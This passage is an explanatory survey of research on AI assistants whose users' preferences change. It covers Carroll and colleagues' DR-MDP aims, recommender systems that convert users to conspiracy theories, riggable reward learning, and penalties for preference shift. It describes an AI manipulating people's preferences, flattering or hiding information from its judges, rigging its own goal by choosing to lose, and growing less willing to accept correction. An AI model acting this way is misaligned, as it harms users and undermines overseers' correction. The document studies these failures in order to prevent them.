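Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also keep θ fixed, but their main example shows how a strong mistaken belief can leave a person powerless. A person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. With two blocks to go, the first shape needs both at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. If the robot's probability for the first shape was b, and it assumes that people simply build efficiently,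 its new probability is

2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added the one at the side, with the same result. Whenever the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, the person cannot prevent it from completing that shape.

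Their solution is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly for what they communicate. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made this obvious by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side as clear evidence for the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, one such action is enough to identify the goal. This could also help after θ changes, since a robot that had spent all week building the second shape would start with the kind of belief that causes the trouble. But the person has to understand how the robot will interpret her, and other researchers have worried that such robots will misread people who aren't trying to communicate.

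*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the reward parameter θ to be different in every round. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. Both receive a reward that depends on the two actions and the current θ, and the assistant sees the reward but never θ.

Their assistant and the person learn a code, so the assistant doesn't need to build up a belief about what the person generally wants. When Ingrid opens her charts, for example, the assistant might check the weather at sea, and when she opens the school calendar, it might book her a day off. If she wants something different tomorrow, she sends a different signal using the same code. The person's algorithm rarely changes the code, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when it does.

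Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with what the best fixed code, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Their algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of that amount, minus a shortfall roughly proportional to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, or to T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on how to announce a new code. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

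The guarantee requires the whole sequence of θs to be fixed before play begins. The θs can vary widely, but they can't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why this matters with an opponent who chooses each θ after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant earns 1 for identifying the preference and 0 otherwise. Whatever the players do, there is at least one preference that the assistant has at most a 50 per cent chance of identifying, and the opponent picks that one. The best fixed code in hindsight would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time, so the players fall short of it by an average of at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

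The result in this small game doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee, because 63.2 per cent of two thirds is only about 42 per cent. With five preferences and four signals, the best code succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. The weaker guarantee then requires a success rate of just over 50 per cent, and it fails. Real cases should be easier, because people's values don't change in order to thwart their assistants. But their values do respond to what happens to them, including what a machine does for them, and the guarantee doesn't cover such changes.

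Actions in the model also have no effects beyond the current round, and that round's θ determines their reward. This is reasonable for a task like checking the weather, but it excludes cases in which an action taken under one θ has its main effects under another.

### Which θ should judge an action?

A robot can solve the tracking problem completely and still not know what to do. Suppose that when Ingrid is thirty, the robot knows that her θ favours the voyage, by 6 to 4 on the earlier figures, and that by thirty-four it will favour staying at home, by 9 to 2. The robot has to decide now whether to sign a boat contract that she can't cancel later.

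Even the robot's willingness to accept correction depends on which θ it serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine has a reason to defer if it is unsure what the person wants and expects her choices to follow those preferences. If the robot's aim is to satisfy the θ she had at thirty, it can't expect the order she gives at thirty-four to cancel the voyage to follow that θ. It can correctly conclude that she has changed, so the order is no evidence about the θ it serves. Better tracking can therefore make the robot less willing to accept correction, since a robot that tracked her less well might have wondered whether it had misjudged her all along.

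Carroll and colleagues make the choice explicit in a model they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of decisions over many steps.) In a DR-MDP, the person's θ can change at each step, and the machine's action can affect the change:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. Carroll and colleagues use θ for everything about a person's state of mind that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate these from preferences. They call a case normatively ambiguous if, as in Ingrid's, no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

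An obvious suggestion is to treat θ as one more fact about the world. The state would then include Ingrid's θ along with her bank balance, and a single unchanging function would score each step:

R(s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

This is a good way to track θ, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it doesn't settle which θ to use for evaluation. The formula contains both the θ before the step and the θ after it. If signing the contract changes Ingrid's θ, someone still has to decide whether to enter 6, 2 or something in between.

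The formula can be read in two ways. The first is as an instruction to use θ_t, the person's θ at the time of the action, but the formula doesn't justify ignoring θ_{t+1} or any other θ. People also care about how they will be treated when their minds are different. Someone who isn't being manipulated now can object to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it, and a rule that always uses the current θ ignores this objection when that future arrives. The second reading is that the formula leaves the choice of θ open, so the designer still has to make it.

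Once the designer has chosen a rule for scoring a whole history of states, actions and θs, the mathematics is easy. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such rule can be turned into an ordinary problem with a fixed reward. The state records everything that has happened, and the machine receives the entire score at the end. Like the economists' method of restoring a fixed utility function by adding the person's state of mind to each outcome, this works for every rule, so it gives the designer no reason to choose one over another.

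They also give two cases with the same structure. In one, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see, but seeing them would make him want them. In the other, a digital trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she would be glad of it once she had more energy. In both cases, the influence scores −100 under the person's original θ and 100 under the new θ. A rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike, even if we are inclined to side with the original Bob and the later Diana.

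## What should an AI aim at when its actions change the person's preferences?

Ingrid's robot had to adapt to a change in her preferences that her son caused, but Bob's recommendation system can change his preferences itself. It can either give Bob what he wants or make him easier to please, depending on what its designers set it to maximise.

### When satisfying people means changing them

In the DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues, a case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every set of preferences θ the person could reach. A θ is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of occurring, so the more ways a machine can change Bob, the more sets of preferences a policy must be best by to avoid ambiguity.

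Bob's rewards for a single step are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original θ | 10 | −100 |
| By the θ of a converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he believes them by the next step, but a step without them restores his original preferences. With those preferences, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer, whereas once converted he wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

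One plausible aim is to score each step by the θ Bob has at that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over H steps, the totals are:

never show them: 10H

always show them: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and converting Bob scores 0. Over three steps, converting Bob scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows with every further step. A recommendation system that learns to maximise clicks over a long period has roughly this aim, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

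Real-time reward can favour a change that neither the original nor the changed self wants. In another of their cases, a person's original self rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone yields 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping yields 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a machine that maximises real-time reward influences them. Yet the original self would score this policy at 5, against 15 for being left alone, and the changed self would score it at 65, against 75. The policy gets the higher total only because the changed self rates both options higher. As with Aneri's two jobs, the comparison is meaningless unless the two selves share a scale.

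If later values cause the trouble, a designer might score every step by the person's initial θ. Carroll and colleagues show that the machine may still change θ, even though it seems to have nothing to gain by doing so. They adapt their example, the writer's curse, from Parfit's account of his own lost wish to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy, but he never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10. Each of those steps is still a success by his initial θ, so the assistant keeps him writing for as long as it runs. It makes him miserable without aiming to change him, because his new feelings are a side effect of getting what he first wanted.

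Using the initial θ also preserves whatever preferences Bob has when the system learns them. If he is already a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will still ask for conspiracy theories.

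### Eight possible aims

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims. In the table, x_t is step t (the state, action and next state), θ_0 and θ_H are the person's first and last values of θ, and under the inaction policy the AI always does nothing.

| Aim | What the machine maximises | Why it seems attractive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[ Σ R_{θ_t}(x_t) ] | The person living through a moment should judge it. | It rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob. |
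| Final reward | E[ Σ R_{θ_H}(x_t) ] | People often judge better in hindsight. | Earlier selves count for nothing, so it converts Bob even over a single step. |
| Initial reward | E[ Σ R_{θ_0}(x_t) ] | Changing θ seems to gain the machine nothing. | It locks in early preferences and can still make Derek miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × R_θ(x_t) ] | People change without machines, and a machine should allow for this. | It still pushes Derek into poetry, and ignores improvements that need the machine's help. |
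| Constrained real-time reward | E[ Σ R_{θ_t}(x_t) ], using only policies under which θ develops as it would under inaction | The machine can't influence θ at all. | It may leave almost nothing except inaction. |
| Myopic reward | E[ R_{θ_t}(x_t) ] for each step separately | A machine that ignores the future has no reason to shape it. | Some influence pays off at once, and the machine becomes less capable. |
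| Privileged reward | E[ Σ R_{θ*}(x_t) ] for one chosen θ* | One set of preferences may be the right one. | Somebody has to choose θ*, and pursuing it can move the person away from it. |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable θ ranks at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy beats for one θ without doing worse for another | No possible self loses by the machine's existence. | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies. |

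The last name combines "unambiguous desirability" with Pareto efficiency, the economists' term for an arrangement in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

Final reward produces an especially strange policy for Derek, in which the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. His old ambition returns, and he looks back on all that poetry with approval. Myopic reward and natural shifts reward also make him a poet, because both use the ambitious θ he has at the start and would have kept if the assistant had done nothing. Apart from a privileged reward with a well-chosen θ*, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD recommend inaction for both men.

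Natural shifts reward works much better for Ingrid. She would have come to prefer staying at home whatever the robot did, so the robot would judge a voyage at thirty-four by the θ she has at thirty-four. Under that θ, staying home scores 9 and the voyage scores 2, so the robot wouldn't sign the boat contract. This aim suits changes that the robot doesn't cause, but its weakness is that a robot may also change someone's preferences for the better.

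Several existing methods each resemble one of the eight aims. Developers commonly train language models on people's comparisons of finished responses. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge a response after it has had its effect. A model trained this way can score well by flattering its judges or hiding information from them. Learning a person's preferences once and then training a system on them is closer to initial reward. Extrapolated volition is a privileged reward, where θ* stands for what people would want under better conditions.

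### Short and long horizons

Bob's system converted him when the horizon was three steps, but not when it was two. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward for cases with finitely many states, no randomness and two possible θs, where a particular action changes the person permanently. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without causing it, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will cause the change. This is because the reward lost in reaching the new θ is fixed, while the gain grows with the horizon.

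The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the system stops, but the arithmetic is much the same. Suppose the original Bob hated the idea of conversion so much that the first step counted as −10,000 instead of −100. Converting him would still score higher from the 113th step on, when the total would be 1,200, against 1,130 for not converting him. If we let his objection grow with the time he would spend converted, the converted Bob could raise his own figures in reply, and the two could go on raising them forever.

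Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence. A system that plans one step ahead can't carry out a ten-step scheme, and it won't accept a loss now for a gain later. But a short horizon can also encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may also let the system learn to encourage addictive use.

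They also construct a case in which influence is worthwhile only over middling horizons. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time:

| Steps | Leaving the person alone | Influencing them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would create the incentive, but lengthening it further to twenty would remove it. If several kinds of influence are available, each with its own thresholds, every horizon may leave an incentive to use at least one of them.

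It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video separately, but ranks the candidates by how long it predicts the whole viewing session will last. Engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans the entire session.

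### Influence compared with what?

To say that a machine influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the machine's policy with the inaction policy, under which it does nothing. A policy influences the person's preferences, θ, if it changes the probability of any course θ could take, relative to inaction. This definition doesn't depend on intentions, so a system that picked videos at random would influence its users if the videos changed what they liked.

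Inaction is easy to define for a robot that can switch itself off, but harder for a recommendation system, which has to show something. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran would choose the baseline according to the setting, so a teaching program might be compared with a human tutor. They also point out that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's life already involves something like addiction. If a smoker would have gone on craving cigarettes without intervention, a machine following constrained real-time reward is not allowed to reduce the craving.

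ParetoUD allows such help if it is acceptable under every reachable θ, so a version of the person who may never exist can veto it. Suppose Bob's system could also offer him a reliable news service. The original Bob rates this at 20, against 10 for nothing, while a converted Bob would rate it at −150, against −100 for nothing. (The news figures are invented.) ParetoUD rules out the news service because the system could have converted Bob, even if it never does. A more persuasive system could produce more versions of Bob, and an objection from any one of them might rule out something useful.

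Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test, so ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the aim is conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible advice about Bob's system, but giving up a therapy program would be a large loss, because people use such programs in order to change.

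ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so an AI can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration and raising his target to three. Every possible version of Charlie ranks this at least as high as inaction, so ParetoUD allows it. But Charlie now rates his situation at −5 instead of −1, because he is anxious and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues consider this result hard to assess. I think most people would want Charlie to have a say in whether an AI makes him anxious for his own benefit.

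These cases have only a few states and hand-picked rewards. One case is enough to prove that an aim sometimes fails, but such cases can't show how often it would fail with real people. Calling a result a failure is also a value judgment, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In these cases, the machine is also assumed to know every θ and how each one arises. This makes the negative results stronger, because they can't be due to ignorance of what the person wants.

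A more serious limitation is that R_θ scores states and actions but not changes in θ. In this model, Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories but not, directly, to becoming someone who wants them. Carroll and colleagues recognise that a fuller model would need to represent such higher-order preferences explicitly.

### A goal the machine can't move

Bob's system changes Bob, but a machine that learns its goal from people can also interfere with the learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 for a banker's goal, which is easy to achieve, but only 1 for a doctor's, which is harder.

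If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to end up with. They show that a machine with a riggable process may even accept a result certain to be worse by every goal it is considering, to push the learning in one direction.

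Now suppose the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent reveals what they both think. This process is uninfluenceable because the right goal depends only on the environment, so the learner can discover it but not change it.

A process that can't be rigged can still be manipulated. Suppose each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss. The child has an even chance of either career whichever parent answers, so the process isn't riggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that its goal will be for white to win. It reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much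 easier than winning.

Uninfluenceable learning would therefore remove an important kind of cheating, and Armstrong and colleagues describe a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. But when a person's values change, someone must first choose which fact the machine should learn. It could be Bob's θ at the start, which is the target of initial reward, or the θ he would have had without the machine, which is the target of natural shifts reward. Both are outside the machine's control, but the machine may still change the person. Derek's assistant could learn his initial ambition perfectly, with no power to alter what it counts as his goal, and then make him a miserable poet.

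### Simulated and real users

Researchers have tried to limit influence in a more realistic setting than Bob's. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and three co-authors trained recommendation systems on simulated users whose preferences responded to what they saw. Some of the systems paid a penalty for shifting those preferences. The authors then scored the recommendations from three points of view:

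| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the users were more satisfied at the time, but the recommendations scored slightly below zero by their original preferences. The penalty reduced satisfaction at the time by about 30 per cent and greatly raised the other two scores. These systems trained with exact knowledge of how the simulated users worked. When the systems trained on an estimated model of the users instead, the total scores were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the method seems to work even with somewhat imperfect knowledge of the users.

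The result is encouraging, but the total weights the three points of view equally, which is the same kind of choice as setting Pettigrew's weights. By real-time reward alone, the system without the penalty is better. We should also expect a system that is penalized for shifting preferences to do well by the preferences people started with. Random recommendations are a questionable stand-in for no influence, since a year of random videos would presumably change people's tastes too.

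*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites several experiments that leave little doubt that AI systems can change people's minds. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the other person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. A system like Bob's could apparently have the opposite effect.

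Platforms can also affect people without presenting arguments. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what they saw in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

These experiments measured opinions, beliefs and moods, all of which Carroll and colleagues include in θ. Most of them provide little evidence about the values that would make Aneri choose one career over another. Someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory may still care about the same things, like the lottery ticket holder who learned that the ticket had won. To detect a change in values, researchers could give an assistant to randomly chosen people and compare them with a control group over several years. They would also need to ask about values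 repeatedly, since people's rankings of their own values shift within minutes even when nobody is influencing them.

### Judging the assistant by its role

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single formula can define the best behaviour when preferences change, but they take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without one. A good teacher, for example, changes what pupils care about, and few parents ask for proof that every person their child could become would approve of the change.

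*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their numbers are identical. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant people to exercise, as Diana presumably knew when she signed up, but a news service's job doesn't include turning readers into conspiracy theorists, however much they come to enjoy it. Under such standards, Derek might get a writing coach who pushes him through the first few months and then asks whether he wants to carry on.

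Roles supply information that reward functions leave out, including what the person agreed to and what the helper is for. Roles are less useful as a guide when they are new. A trainer can draw on centuries of custom, but a general-purpose assistant that manages Ingrid's money, answers her questions about motherhood and keeps her company has no close human equivalent. The standards for this new role will also come from people whose views such assistants may already have influenced.

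### Limiting how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran keep the mathematics but add limits. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, over the whole time the person uses it, and may use only policies that meet certain conditions. It must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. The person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went when they look back at the end. The system must not increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape the person's preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

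The remaining condition limits influence directly. At each time t, the system compares the person's expected θ under its own policy π with their expected θ under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between E[θ_t under π] and E[θ_t under π₀]

Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of all the Δ(t) must stay within a budget B.

If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob violates the condition about factual beliefs, but nudging Diana off the sofa does not. None of the eight aims could separate these two cases. The condition about looking back is less reliable, so it has to be combined with the others. It excludes a life that Derek hates by the end, but Bob's conversion would satisfy it, because he is glad of it afterwards.

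The limit on influence compares only averages, so it can miss large changes. Suppose θ is a political position between −1 and 1, and Bob would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system with a 50 per cent chance of driving him to −1 and a 50 per cent chance of driving him to 1 would leave his expected position at 0, so Δ(t) would also be 0. Survey averages can hide the effects of life events in the same way when those events push people in opposite directions. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would reveal such changes, and Kanwal and Tran mention distances between probability distributions for some ways of representing preferences.

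The proposal leaves δ, B, the baseline and the measure of distance for others to settle. These choices will decide most real cases. A budget small enough to protect Bob could also rule out a language course that gives someone a lasting love of Italian.

### Assistants that hold people back

An assistant can also do harm by keeping people as they are. Armstrong's fixed utility function and Bob's reward lock-in both raised this worry for one person. Tomašev and colleagues model it for whole populations. Each person has values V, their assistant has a picture M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. Leaving out friends and random variation, the changes at each step are:

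change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the person towards its picture of them with strength α, experience pulls them towards E with strength w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. The picture is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant acts as a drag. If E moves a distance v at every step, the person eventually trails it by

v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

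With the model's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), this is 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps' worth of movement. If the assistant had no influence, it would be 20. An assistant that learned five times as fast, with λ at 0.5, would reduce it to 24.

People may not notice the drag, because the gap between their values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v / λ, which doesn't depend on α, the strength of the pull. A stronger pull therefore leaves people further behind social change while their assistant seems to understand them as well as ever. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. If institutions also respond to what people value, the drag slows social change too, so people have less to catch up with but also less to move towards.

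The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past, so it describes one danger of a machine that personalises too faithfully but leaves out Bob's danger, that a machine will pull him somewhere new. Its people are also simulated, so the doubled lag illustrates how the drag works and is not a forecast.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull, and learns faster, when a person's values are far from E. In their simulations, this lets people recover from a sudden social change that would otherwise have trapped them. But the assistant has to know what E is. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claim about E and accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral duty. If Bob's neighbours all became conspiracy theorists and life went more smoothly for those who joined them, E would move towards conspiracy theories. The adaptive assistant would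 then weaken its pull towards Bob's old values when he most needed help keeping them.
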